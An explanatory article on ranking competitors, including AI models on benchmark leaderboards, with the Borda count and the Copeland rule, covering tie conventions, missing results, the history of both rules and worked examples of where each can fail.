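# Ranking competitors across many questions with the Borda count and the Copeland rule, and how each can fail

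## The task and the terms it needs

The Borda count and the Copeland rule each combine many rankings of the same competitors into one. The Borda count gives a competitor points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. The Copeland rule compares competitors two at a time and counts how many opponents each one beats. Both began as election methods, where the rankings are ballots. Organisers of sports tournaments have used them too, and they have recently become common in tests of AI models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) names MTEB, a public benchmark, as the most prominent leaderboard that uses the Borda count directly.

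The task is to turn a table of results into a single ranking of the competitors. Each row is a competitor, such as a player, a team, an algorithm, an AI model or a candidate. Each column is a question, which means anything that puts the competitors in some order, such as an exam item, a race or one judge's scorecard. Each cell holds a competitor's result on a question. In the simplest case, every competitor has faced every question.

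### Why not take the average

The obvious method is to average each row and sort by the average. This is the usual method in AI benchmarking, and it works well when a point means the same thing in every column. For example, if each column is the yearly profit of one of ten shops, in dollars, and each competitor is a manager who has run all ten, the average is what the owner cares about.

Suppose one question is worth 10 points and another 1,000. Competitor A scores 9 and 500, and competitor B scores 3 and 510. B has the higher average, 256.5 against 254.5. If we divide the scores on the second question by 100, A leads by 7 to 4.05, so the choice of units decides the winner. In a test on synthetic scores in *What are the best systems?* (2022), doubling the scores of a single task pushed the error of the average-based ranking above 90%. Rankings built only from the order on each task did not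 change, because multiplying a task's scores by a positive number preserves their order.

Sometimes the measures have no common unit. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of computer-vision models, mixes measures of image quality, where higher is better, with measures of error, where lower is better. It therefore ranks the models on each measure and averages the ranks. Other criteria are only ordinal. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of interpretability. A judge may be able to tell which of two models is easier to interpret without being able to put a number on the difference, which averaging requires.

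Averaging scores can cause problems even when every question uses the same scale. If A beats B by 2 points on nine questions and loses by 30 on the tenth, B's average is 1.2 points higher because of that one question. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) warns that systems may top a leaderboard because of outlier tasks like this. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a less visible problem. Scores have a ceiling, so systems bunch up near it on easy tasks, and tasks with more headroom get more weight in the average than anyone intended.

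Whether the 30-point loss should decide the comparison depends on what it represents. If it represents a real disaster, as when a manager earns slightly more in nine shops but burns down the tenth, the average should count it in full. A method that uses only who finished ahead of whom discards the size of every gap, whether or not the gap is meaningful.

### Questions as voters

A large theory of methods that use only order existed before anyone ranked computer programs, because a ballot in a ranked election records only an order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory by treating each task as a voter and the competitors as candidates, then combining the votes with a voting rule. The paper illustrates this with an invented pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. Nobody can convert baskets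 into seconds, but every event still has a first, second and third place, and a voting rule needs only these placings.

The translation brings a small vocabulary with it. The *per-question ranking* is the order of the competitors on one question, ties allowed. The *margin* of A over B compares those two across all the questions:

margin of A over B = (questions with A ahead of B) − (questions with B ahead of A)

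A question on which they tie adds nothing, and the margin of B over A is the same number with its sign reversed. When the margin is positive, A beats B. A *Condorcet winner* is a competitor with a positive margin against every other competitor. There can never be two of them, since each would have to beat the other, but there may be none. The smallest table without one has three competitors and three questions:

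| Position | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A is ahead of B on questions 1 and 3, B is ahead of C on questions 1 and 2, and C is ahead of A on questions 2 and 3. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1. This is a *majority cycle*. It appears only when we count across columns, since each column on its own ranks the three in a consistent order.

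Two questions cannot produce a cycle, even with ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each of the three margins is at least 1, so they sum to at least 3. Each question's ranking can add at most 1 to that sum, because a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C, which adds 1 to two of the margins and subtracts 1 from the third. A cycle therefore needs at least three questions.

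Cycles do occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues compared language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, treating accuracy, answering time and output length as three voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, the same pattern as in the table above. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but that figure needs some care because they searched many triples of measures, and accuracy and speed tend to conflict. Rankings by accuracy on the 57 subjects would probably disagree with one another less than rankings by accuracy and by speed do.

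### A five-question example

The running example is a small table of three competitors and five questions. The order is A, B, C on three questions and B, C, A on the other two.

| Competitor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

A is ahead of B on three questions and behind on two, a margin of 1, and has the same record against C. B is ahead of C on all five questions, a margin of 5. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner, though by the smallest margin possible with five questions and no ties. A is also last on two questions, while B is first or second on all five.

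### Where the likeness ends

Democratic elections count ballots equally because voters have a stake in the result and an equal claim to be heard, so discarding a ballot wrongs the person who cast it. An examiner can drop a question or count it twice without wronging anyone. The only issue is whether the table still measures what the examiner wants to know. Lanctot and colleagues accordingly leave the weights of the tasks to whoever runs the evaluation.

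An electorate is also usually the whole body whose opinion matters, whereas questions are a sample. Thirty problems from a mathematics contest stand in for all the problems the contest might have set. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each is equally likely to come out ahead on any question, independently of the other questions and without ties. Of the 32 equally likely patterns over five questions, 20 are 3–2 splits, so chance alone produces a lead like A's over B about 62% of the time. Only two patterns, about 6%, are 5–0 sweeps. A 3–2 lead would decide an election with five voters, but it is almost no evidence that one competitor is better than another. B's lead over C is the only one in the example that deserves much confidence.

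Many questions in exams and AI benchmarks have only two results, right and wrong. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking from such a question as having two levels, with all the competitors who solved it tied above all those who didn't. A question that everybody or nobody solves leaves all the competitors tied.

When each question ranks competitors on only two levels, right or wrong, comparing them pair by pair gives the same order as counting correct answers. Questions that both A and B got right cancel out of the margin, so the margin of A over B is A's number of right answers minus B's. Whoever has more right answers therefore beats whoever has fewer, and a majority cycle is impossible because the counts put the competitors in a consistent order.

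Results from Hariri and colleagues fit this. They ran 20 AI models on four sets of 30 olympiad-style mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem, and compared 72 ranking methods. When they pooled the four sets and kept one attempt per problem, 21 methods, including several voting rules, tied with plain accuracy for the closest match to the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. That reference ranking was itself based on an average, so the result does not establish that any of the methods finds the best model. It does suggest that on such data the choice of voting rule matters much less than the number of questions and attempts. The choice starts to matter when questions separate the competitors more finely, as race times, graded essays and judges' orderings do.

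### Where the two rules came from

On the surviving evidence, Copeland's rule is older than the Borda count, though its name is more recent. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan philosopher and missionary, wrote three texts on electing church officials, which Hägele and Pukelsheim edited and translated in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (2001). The earliest, written between 1274 and 1283, describes an election in which the sixteen electors are also the candidates, which gives 120 pairs. For each pair, the two members leave the hall, the others vote on which is worthier, and a clerk puts a dot beside the winner's letter, or beside both letters if the vote ties. The candidate with the most dots takes the office. Apart from the treatment of ties, this is Copeland's rule.

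Popular accounts often credit the Copeland rule to Llull's treatise of 1299, but that text describes a knockout, in which the winner of each duel meets the next candidate. With 16 candidates, this takes 15 duels instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Scholars have disagreed about the method in a chapter of his novel *Blaquerna* (1283), in which nuns elect an abbess. McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, took it for a Borda count. They considered the Copeland rule but rejected that reading because they had no other evidence that Llull had the idea in mind. Llull's earliest text on voting, which was not yet in print when they wrote, seems to provide that evidence, because the clerk records who won each duel but not by how many votes, which leaves no vote totals to add.

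Llull's electors are more like exam questions than modern voters are. They swore to choose the worthiest candidate, and Llull believed the procedure would find the one true answer, God's, rather than a compromise among opinions.

Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464), a German churchman, copied out Llull's 1299 treatise and then proposed a different method in his *De concordantia catholica* (1433/34). It elects the king by giving candidates points for rank, which is essentially the Borda count. An editor in 1959 thought he had taken the method from Llull, but Hägele and Pukelsheim concluded in a later study that his claim to originality was justified.

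Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer, reinvented the method three and a half centuries later. In *On elections by ballot*, he objected to choosing whoever has the most first places. In his example, eight of 21 electors put A first, seven put B first and six put C first. A wins, although the other thirteen all rank A last. Barnett points out in *The French Connection* that C beats both A and B head to head, which Borda did not mention.

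The minutes of the Academy of Sciences in Paris show that Borda read his memoir there on 21 July 1784, a week after the Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, announced a book on the mathematics of voting. Reference works date the memoir to 1770 or 1781, but both dates are doubtful. Borda said that he had presented the ideas to the Academy in June 1770, but Brian (2008) reports in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents* that no historian has found a trace of such a paper. Condorcet added the memoir to the Academy's volume for 1781, which was still in press and came out in 1784.

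Condorcet's *Essai* followed in 1785. McLean and London credit Condorcet with discovering there that Borda's method sometimes fails to elect the candidate who beats every other, and that such a candidate may not exist. According to a biographical note, *Jean-Charles de Borda*, the Academy nevertheless adopted Borda's method for its elections around 1798 and dropped it within about two years, apparently under Bonaparte's influence.

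By about 1820 Condorcet's work on voting had been forgotten. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, worked out much of the same theory again and named the cycle in 1876, but his work also went unread. The subject became a lasting discipline only with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Duncan Black in the 1950s. The count of pairwise wins is now named after Copeland, whose *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function* (1951) was a mimeographed paper for a seminar at the University of Michigan. Llull had counted such wins with dots nearly seven centuries earlier.

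## Turning results into a ranking on each question, and handling ties

Both rules start from a ranking of the competitors on each question, from best to worst, with the best in position 1. For results such as race times or error counts, the lowest number is best. Competitors with equal results each take the mean of the positions they fill together, called the *tie-averaged rank*. With L competitors, a rank of r earns L − r Borda points.

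Suppose three runners finish in 50.1, 50.1 and 52.0 seconds. The two fastest share positions 1 and 2, so each gets the average rank of 1.5 and earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points. The slowest has a rank of 3 and earns 0 points. Averaging the points for first and second place, (2 + 1)/2, also gives 1.5 points.

A quicker way to get the same points, without computing ranks, is to give each competitor one point for every competitor it beat and half a point for every competitor it tied. Each of the fast runners beat one rival and tied with one, so each gets 1.5 points. The two methods always agree. If m competitors are ahead of a group of t who tie, the group fills positions m + 1 to m + t, whose mean is m + (t + 1)/2. Subtracting that mean from L leaves (L − m − t) + (t − 1)/2, which is the number of competitors below the group plus half the number of others in it.

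### Other ways of scoring a tie

When two runners tie for first, newspapers usually print the places as 1, 1, 3, giving both runners the best of the positions they share. Giving them the worst instead makes it 2, 2, 3. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2015) describes these two conventions, averaging, and a fourth called rounding down, for a ballot that ranks A first, B and C tied behind A, and D last. Rounding down counts the levels below a candidate, however many candidates share each level.

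| Convention | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-averaged rank | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Best shared rank | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Worst shared rank | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Levels below | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Averaging is the only one of the four methods that awards the same total number of points regardless of ties. Each pair of competitors splits one point, either 1 and 0 or a half each, so L competitors always receive L(L − 1)/2 points in total, or 6 when L is 4. Best shared rank adds t(t − 1)/2 points for every group of t competitors who tie, and worst shared rank subtracts the same number. If ten of twenty competitors tie for first, best shared rank adds 45 points to the usual 190, all of them to the tied ten, because each is credited with beating the other nine. With averaging, the field's average win rate is exactly one half on every question, which gives a fixed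 reference point for the mean win rate.

The remaining option is to break every tie. A second criterion, such as time taken, is a reasonable tie-breaker if the examiner cares about it. A program that ranks competitors by their position in a sorted list will often break ties by something arbitrary, such as alphabetical order, without anyone having chosen to. A coin toss is fair in the long run, because each competitor's average over many tosses approaches the tie-averaged points, but any single ranking still depends partly on luck.

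Copeland depends only on who is ahead of whom on each question, so it gives the same answer under all four conventions in the table. Forced tie-breaking, however, can reverse the winner of a pairwise comparison. If A and B tie on 99 questions and B wins the hundredth, B has a margin of 1. Breaking the ties alphabetically gives A a margin of 98 instead.

### When answers are only right or wrong

The choice of convention matters most on tests with right and wrong answers, where nearly everyone ties with someone. Suppose k of the L competitors get a question right. With tie-averaging, a competitor who got it right beats the L − k who didn't and ties with the other k − 1. A competitor who got it wrong beats nobody and ties with the other L − k − 1. The difference between their points is

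(L − k) + (k − 1)/2 − (L − k − 1)/2 = L/2

A right answer is worth L/2 points more than a wrong one whatever the value of k, so the gap is the same on easy and hard questions. A competitor's Borda score is therefore L/2 times its number of right answers, plus a constant that is the same for every competitor, and ranking by Borda score gives the same order as ranking by accuracy.

Suppose k of L competitors answer a question correctly. With best shared rank, those k competitors all have rank 1 and the rest have rank k + 1, so the gap is k points and the questions that most people solve count the most. With worst shared rank, the ranks are k and L, so the gap is L − k points and the hardest questions count the most. For example, suppose ten competitors face two questions, everyone except B solves the first, and only B solves the second. A and B have one right answer each, but A finishes 8 points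 ahead of B with best shared rank and 8 points behind with worst shared rank.

| Convention | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-averaged rank | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Best shared rank | 9 + 8 = 17 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Worst shared rank | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

Worst shared rank is a poor choice for an examiner who wants hard questions to count for more, because it makes a question's weight depend on how many of the current entrants solved it.

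Counting levels also gives the accuracy order here, since right and wrong answers are always one level apart. But when an exam mixes kinds of question, it gives right-or-wrong questions much less weight than finely graded ones. With ten competitors, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is nine points on an essay where all ten get different marks, but only one point on a right-or-wrong question. Under tie-averaging, the gaps are nine and five points.

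Copeland also ranks competitors by accuracy on such tests, because whoever has more right answers wins the pair, as the previous section showed. A competitor's Copeland score is the number of opponents with fewer right answers minus the number with more. Four competitors with 9, 7, 7 and 2 right answers have Copeland scores of 3, 0, 0 and −3.

One way to handle ties is to leave them out and report the share of decided comparisons that a competitor won. Scorio, the software library that Hariri and colleagues released with their comparison of ranking methods, includes a win rate of this kind alongside Borda and Copeland. This win rate can differ between competitors with the same accuracy. Suppose four competitors answer three questions. Only A solves the first, everyone except A solves the second, and only A and B solve the third. A and B each have two right answers and a Borda score of 5.5.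 But A won five of its eight decided comparisons, or 62.5%, and B won three of four, or 75%. B ranks higher because it had fewer decided comparisons, which doesn't mean it did better.

Nobody needs Borda or Copeland, then, for a test that is marked right or wrong and taken once. Marks out of twenty would give them something to work with. So would repeated attempts, as when an examiner puts each problem to each AI model several times and ranks the models by how many attempts succeeded. The documentation of Scorio has a small example with three models, two questions and three attempts at each:

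| Model | Solved on Q1 | Solved on Q2 | Total solved | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Y and Z each succeeded on three attempts, so they tie on accuracy, but Borda ranks Z higher. When Hariri and colleagues counted all 80 attempts at each olympiad problem, neither Borda nor Copeland exactly matched the accuracy ranking on any of their four problem sets.

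The new order may not be better, because accuracy over all the attempts already uses the repeats and also keeps the size of each difference. Suppose A solves one problem on all 80 attempts and B solves it on 10, while B solves another on 41 attempts and A solves it on 40. If we rank A and B on each question by their number of successful attempts, the two questions cancel.

### Near-ties

The example of 41 against 40 shows a general problem with ranks. Two models tie only if their results are exactly equal, and any difference, however small, puts them at least a full place apart. If the top eight of ten models have different scores between 70 and 71% on some test, the best gets 9 Borda points and the eighth gets 2, though less than one percentage point separates them.

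Differences of that size are often due to chance. A score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of items alone. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that an AI model's benchmark score can move by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 when the testing software changes.

How much harm this does depends on the number of questions. If luck settles the near-ties independently on each question, its effect mostly evens out over several hundred questions, but it can decide the ranking when there are only ten benchmarks.

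The simplest remedy is to round the scores before ranking them, but small differences can still decide places near a rounding boundary. If scores are rounded to whole points, 70.6 and 71.4 tie at 71, while 71.4 and 71.6 get different places even though they are much closer together.

A tolerance band avoids this by treating two results as tied if they differ by less than a set amount. But two results can then each tie with a third without tying with each other. With a band of one point, 70.0 ties with 70.8 and 70.8 ties with 71.6, but 71.6 beats 70.0. No ranking can express that, even one that allows ties. Borda and Copeland can still use it, because both need only the result for each pair. The competitors score 0.5, 1 and 1.5 Borda points, which add up to the usual 3. An examiner who wants a proper ranking can instead put everyone within a point of the leader in first place, then repeat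 with the best of the rest. In this example, 71.6 and 70.8 tie for first, with 70.0 behind. If the leader withdraws, however, 70.8 and 70.0 tie, so how two competitors compare can depend on whether a third takes part.

The band should be about as wide as the noise, and it is easy to make it too wide. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked whether predicted scores kept pairs of models in the right order, they allowed a margin of five points, which is reasonable for scores collected from many sources under different conditions. But if one model leads another by half a point on each of forty benchmarks, that is strong evidence that it is better, and a one-point band would count every benchmark as a tie.

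*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) replaces each model's rank on a task with a confidence interval, such as "between 2nd and 5th", and combines these into an interval for the whole leaderboard. Intervals reflect the uncertainty in the scores better than single ranks do. However, the intervals on each task are somewhat conservative, which makes them wide, and the method needs every model to have a result on every task.

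### Ballots that stop early

The table often has gaps, and how to handle a gap depends on why it is there. A voter who lists three candidates out of five has usually passed over the other two, so it is fair to rank them below the three. A model with no score on a benchmark may never have taken it, in which case the gap is not evidence of how well it would have done. Research on voting has mostly studied the first case, where voters leave some candidates off their ballots.

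Three treatments are common. The names below come from Fox and Bruyns (2025), *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, which follows Borda in giving a listed last place 1 point instead of 0. The points are for a ballot that lists three of five candidates.

| Variant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Each unlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
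| Modified | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Averaged | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 |

The averaged count treats unlisted candidates as tied for last and averages their points, so the total stays constant, as it does with all tie-averaging. Under the untreated count, a voter who lists only a favourite gives that candidate the full 5 points and every rival 0, which strongly tempts voters to list only one name. The modified count removes that temptation because a ballot with one name gives that candidate only a single point. But voters who know only two of the candidates must then rank strangers to give their favourite full support. In the 2021 mayoral election in East Hampton, they could have had to rank as many as 66 names. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) includes close relatives of all three counts under the names rounding up, rounding down and average score.

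Fox and Bruyns tested the three on the ballots from 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. They added two variants with steeper points. In a race with six candidates, the quadratic count gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the exponential count gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both share the leftover points equally among unlisted candidates, as the averaged count does. The elections had used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next name on them. Fox and Bruyns recomputed the winner under each variant and searched for five kinds of failure, among others:

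- a candidate with more than half of the first places loses;
- the Condorcet winner loses;
- removing some of the losers changes the winner;
- a group of voters could make a favourite win by listing fewer names;
- a group of voters could make an acceptable candidate beat the winner by moving that candidate to the top of their ballots.

| Failure | Untreated | Modified | Averaged | Quadratic | Exponential |
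|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favourite loses | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Condorcet winner loses | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Removing losers changes the winner | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Shorter ballots would pay | 46.6% | impossible | 22.3% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Promoting a compromise would pay | 10% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

The first row gives percentages of the 228 elections that had a majority favourite, the second of the 419 that had a Condorcet winner, and the third of the 396 that had ten or fewer candidates.

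All five variants picked the same winner in 384 of the 421 elections, about 91%, so the treatment of short ballots usually made no difference. One exception was a two-candidate council election in San Leandro, California, in 2018. There, 11,902 voters put Aguilar first and 11,358 put Thomas first, but Thomas wins the untreated count by 30,286 points to 30,226. The flaw is that this count gives a listed last place 1 point and an unlisted one 0. A ballot with both names therefore gave the favourite a one-point lead, while a ballot with one name gave a two-point lead, and more of Thomas's supporters listed only one name. If both kinds of last place were worth 0, every ballot would give a one-point lead and Aguilar would win by 544 points, as happens under the modified and averaged counts.

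In a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives, the averaged count gives a result that looks wrong. Flora beats Vance by 92.5 points out of roughly 20,900, even though Vance had 52% of the first places. The averaged count treats the 3,907 voters who listed only Vance as indifferent between the two rivals, and gives Flora 1.5 points from each of their ballots. The untreated count gives Flora nothing from these ballots, and Vance wins easily. The ballots don't record whether those voters were indifferent or just wanted Vance and stopped writing.

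The voters in the table were filling in ballots for an instant runoff, and some would presumably have filled them in differently for a Borda count. The last two rows show only that a suitable group of voters existed, which a computer found using every ballot. In a Minneapolis council race, 950 of 1,589 suitable voters, with different favourites, would have had to agree on the same compromise, which Fox and Bruyns think would be very hard to organise. The 46.6% for the untreated count is more worrying than the rest, because any voter can see the advantage of listing one name and act on it without organising with others.

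### Results that nobody collected

Most cells in public tables of AI results are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered the published scores of 188 models on 316 benchmarks in May 2026 and found only 7.6% of the cells filled. Merging duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. A much stricter cut, to 41 models and 69 benchmarks, still left more than half the table blank. Keeping only the benchmarks that have a score for every model is therefore rarely an option.

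Averaging only the scores a competitor has favors competitors that are missing from the hard questions. Counting each absence as a last place penalizes competitors for questions they were never given.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, proposed a way to rank language-processing systems when some results are missing. For each question, they take every complete ranking that agrees with the known results and average each system's points over all of them. Suppose B beat C and nobody tested A. A could have come first, second or third, which gives three complete rankings. B earns 1, 2 and 2 points in them, a mean of 5/3. C earns 0, 0 and 1, a mean of 1/3, and A earns 2, 1 and 0, a mean of 1. These means are then added up across questions, as in the usual Borda count. Listing all the rankings is impractical for more than about ten systems, so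 they worked out a formula that gives the averages directly.

Under this scheme, a competitor that wasn't tested on a question always gets (L − 1)/2 points for it, the middle of the scale. That is a sensible guess when nothing is known about the competitor, but a poor one when it is known to be strong or weak. In the five-question example from the previous section, A comes last on questions 4 and 5. If A had not been tested on those two, it would get 1 point for each instead of 0. If it had not been tested on the three questions it wins, it would get 1 point for each instead of 2.

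To test their method, Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from four collections of language benchmarks and compared each method's ranking with the one it gave on the full data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method's τ was more than 0.1 higher than that of plain averaging. The two methods also ranked systems quite differently from each other, with an average τ between 0.17 and 0.36 depending on the collection.

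This shows that the method is stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. The test was also easier than real use because it deleted scores at random. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, the gaps follow a pattern. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and the rest of the table is sparse. If companies mostly leave out the benchmarks on which their models do badly, filling the gaps with middling points makes those models look better than they are.

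Another approach is to replace a missing result with a plausible one. When a method cannot handle a dataset, *TabArena* (2025), a running benchmark of machine-learning methods for data in tables, enters the result of a random forest, a standard older method, with default settings. This makes practical sense, since people whose data a method can't handle must use something else. But the substitutes can be bad outliers for an otherwise strong method, and some of the methods change places under summary measures that give less weight to outliers.

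Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict the missing scores instead. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences between models across benchmarks, so a missing score can be estimated from the existing ones. Half of their predictions for hidden scores were within 4.6 points of the true score. That is accurate enough to place a model in the upper or lower part of the field, which filling in a middling score can't do. But an error of 4.6 points is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models, so anyone who ranks a table filled in this way should treat close predicted scores as ties.

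## Adding up Borda points, and what they reward

Once every question has a ranking, with ties averaged, the only step left is addition. For M questions and L competitors,

Borda score = sum over the M questions of (L − tie-averaged rank)

In the five-question example L is 3, so first place earns 2 points, second place earns 1 and third place earns nothing.

| Competitor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Borda score |
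|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

B comes first, although A has more first places and ranks above B on three of the five questions. Each question is worth 3 points in total, so the scores must add up to 15, which is a quick check on the arithmetic.

Some authors give first place L points and last place 1. If every ranking covers every competitor, this adds one point per question to each competitor's total and leaves the order unchanged.

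### The score as a sum of margins

Recall that a competitor's points on a question equal the number of opponents it beat plus half the number it tied. So each opponent contributes 1, ½ or 0 points per question, which is the same as ½ plus half of +1, 0 or −1. Over M questions against one opponent, the first parts add up to M/2, and the +1s, 0s and −1s add up to the margin. Summing over all L − 1 opponents gives

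Borda score = M(L − 1)/2 + ½ × (sum of the competitor's margins)

The first term is the same for everyone and equals the average score of the field, which is 5 in the example. A has margins of 1 and 1, so its score is 5 + (1 + 1)/2 = 6. B has margins of −1 and 5, so its score is 5 + (−1 + 5)/2 = 7. C has margins of −1 and −5, so its score is 5 + (−1 − 5)/2 = 2.

The margins are therefore the only part of the table that affects the Borda score. In the three-question majority cycle from the first section, each competitor wins one pair by 1 and loses another by 1, so its margins cancel and all three score 3.

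Subtracting one competitor's score from another's shows where a lead comes from:

score of A − score of B = margin of A over B + ½ × (A's margins over all the others − B's margins over all the others)

Here that is 1 + ½ × (1 − 5) = −1. A gains a point from its direct record against B and loses two because B did much better than A did against C. In a large field, the direct record matters very little. With 20 competitors, 19 points separate first place from last on a question. One comes from beating the last competitor directly, and the other 18 from the competitors in between.

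### Average rank and mean win rate

Two other common summaries, the average rank and the mean win rate, are the Borda score on different scales. For a Borda score B, the average rank is L − B/M and the mean win rate is B/(M(L − 1)), where M(L − 1) is the highest possible score.

| Competitor | Borda score | Average rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 1.6 | 70% |
| A | 6 | 1.8 | 60% |
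| C | 2 | 2.6 | 20% |

All three give the same order if ties count one half and every competitor has faced every question. If a win rate counts only outright wins, the order can change. In the earlier example of ten competitors and two questions, everyone except B solves the first question and only B solves the second. A and B have the same average rank, 5.5, but A wins outright in one of its 18 comparisons and B in nine, so their win rates are 6% and 50%.

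Missing results can also make Borda totals and average ranks order competitors differently. A question that a competitor never took counts as a last place in its point total but is left out of its average rank.

Borda's rule is thus sometimes used without the name, though MTEB, a benchmark that ranks embedding models, does use it. Embedding models are programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *MMTEB* (2025), which describes the benchmark's multilingual version, ranks the models by Borda count, treating each task as a voter. It gives a model half a point for each opponent it ties with, which is usually called the "tournament" method. It also reports average scores over all tasks and by category of task.

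Developers quote Borda ranks when they release a model. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) claims that its model ranks first among those with fewer than 500 million parameters on the multilingual, English and code leaderboards, whether ranked by mean score over tasks, mean score over task types or Borda count. One of its tables lists only these small models, but the Borda ranks it gives are their places among models of all sizes.

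The mean win rate is the more familiar form in tests of language models. Gordienko and colleagues call it widely used and cite HELM, a suite of such tests from Stanford University. They note that it ranks the models in the same order as the Borda count when no question has ties.

Papers that compare machine-learning methods often report average ranks instead of Borda points. The average ranks in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* amount to a Borda count.

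### What earns a high score

A competitor scores well by beating many opponents on many questions, no matter which opponents they are. B's 5–0 record against C, the weakest competitor, adds 2.5 points to its score relative to an even record, while A's 3–2 record against B adds only half a point. Because the full margin counts, a narrow lead that might be luck affects the score much less than a clean sweep does. But a competitor can also rise a long way by beating weak opponents on more questions than its rivals do.

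A competitor that always comes second can earn more Borda points than one that usually comes first. Suppose 20 competitors face 20 questions. A competitor that comes second every time earns 18 points per question, or 360 in total. A specialist that comes first on 18 questions and last on the other two earns 18 × 19 = 342. With a nineteenth first place, the specialist would lead by 361 to 360.

| Competitors | Share of first places a first-or-last specialist needs to match a steady second |
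|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 95% |

The specialist loses because it comes last on its two bad questions. If it had come tenth on both, it would have earned 20 more points and won by 362 to 360.

Whether a ranking should reward consistency in this way depends on how people will use it. Someone who has to choose one tool for every job has good reason to avoid a tool that comes last on a tenth of them. But if people can switch tools from job to job, they want to know which one comes first on each, and may never use a tool that is consistently second.

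The Borda winner is also the competitor that needs the fewest swaps between neighbours to reach the top of every ranking. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, recall that Farkas and Nitzan gave this description in 1979, after Young showed in 1974 that four axioms single out the Borda rule.

When there are no ties, a competitor in position r needs r − 1 swaps to reach the top, so its total over the M questions is M(L − 1) minus its Borda score. The competitor with the highest Borda score therefore needs the fewest swaps. In the example, A needs two swaps on each of questions 4 and 5, for a total of 4. B needs one on each of the first three questions, for a total of 3, and C needs 8. By this measure, B is the closest to ranking first on every question.

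### What a head-to-head record guarantees

A is the Condorcet winner in the example and doesn't come first, but the margin formula implies that a Condorcet winner can never come last. Its margins are all positive, so their sum is positive and its score is above the field's average, which means someone else must be below the average. By the same reasoning, a competitor that loses to every other has a negative sum and a score below the average, so it can never come first.

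Borda wanted this second guarantee. In his example with 21 electors, the average Borda score is 21 × 2/2 = 21. A has the most first places, with eight, but the other thirteen electors rank it last, so it scores 8 × 2 = 16. That is below the average, so A cannot win, however the thirteen order B and C.

Neither guarantee holds when we count only first places. In Borda's example, the competitor that loses to every other finishes first. A Condorcet winner can even finish last, because everyone may put it second, and then it has no first places.

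### One point for every step

Every step up a ranking is worth one point, whether from second to first or from twentieth to nineteenth. This is an assumption about value that cannot be tested against the data. An examiner who thinks first place is special can give it extra points.

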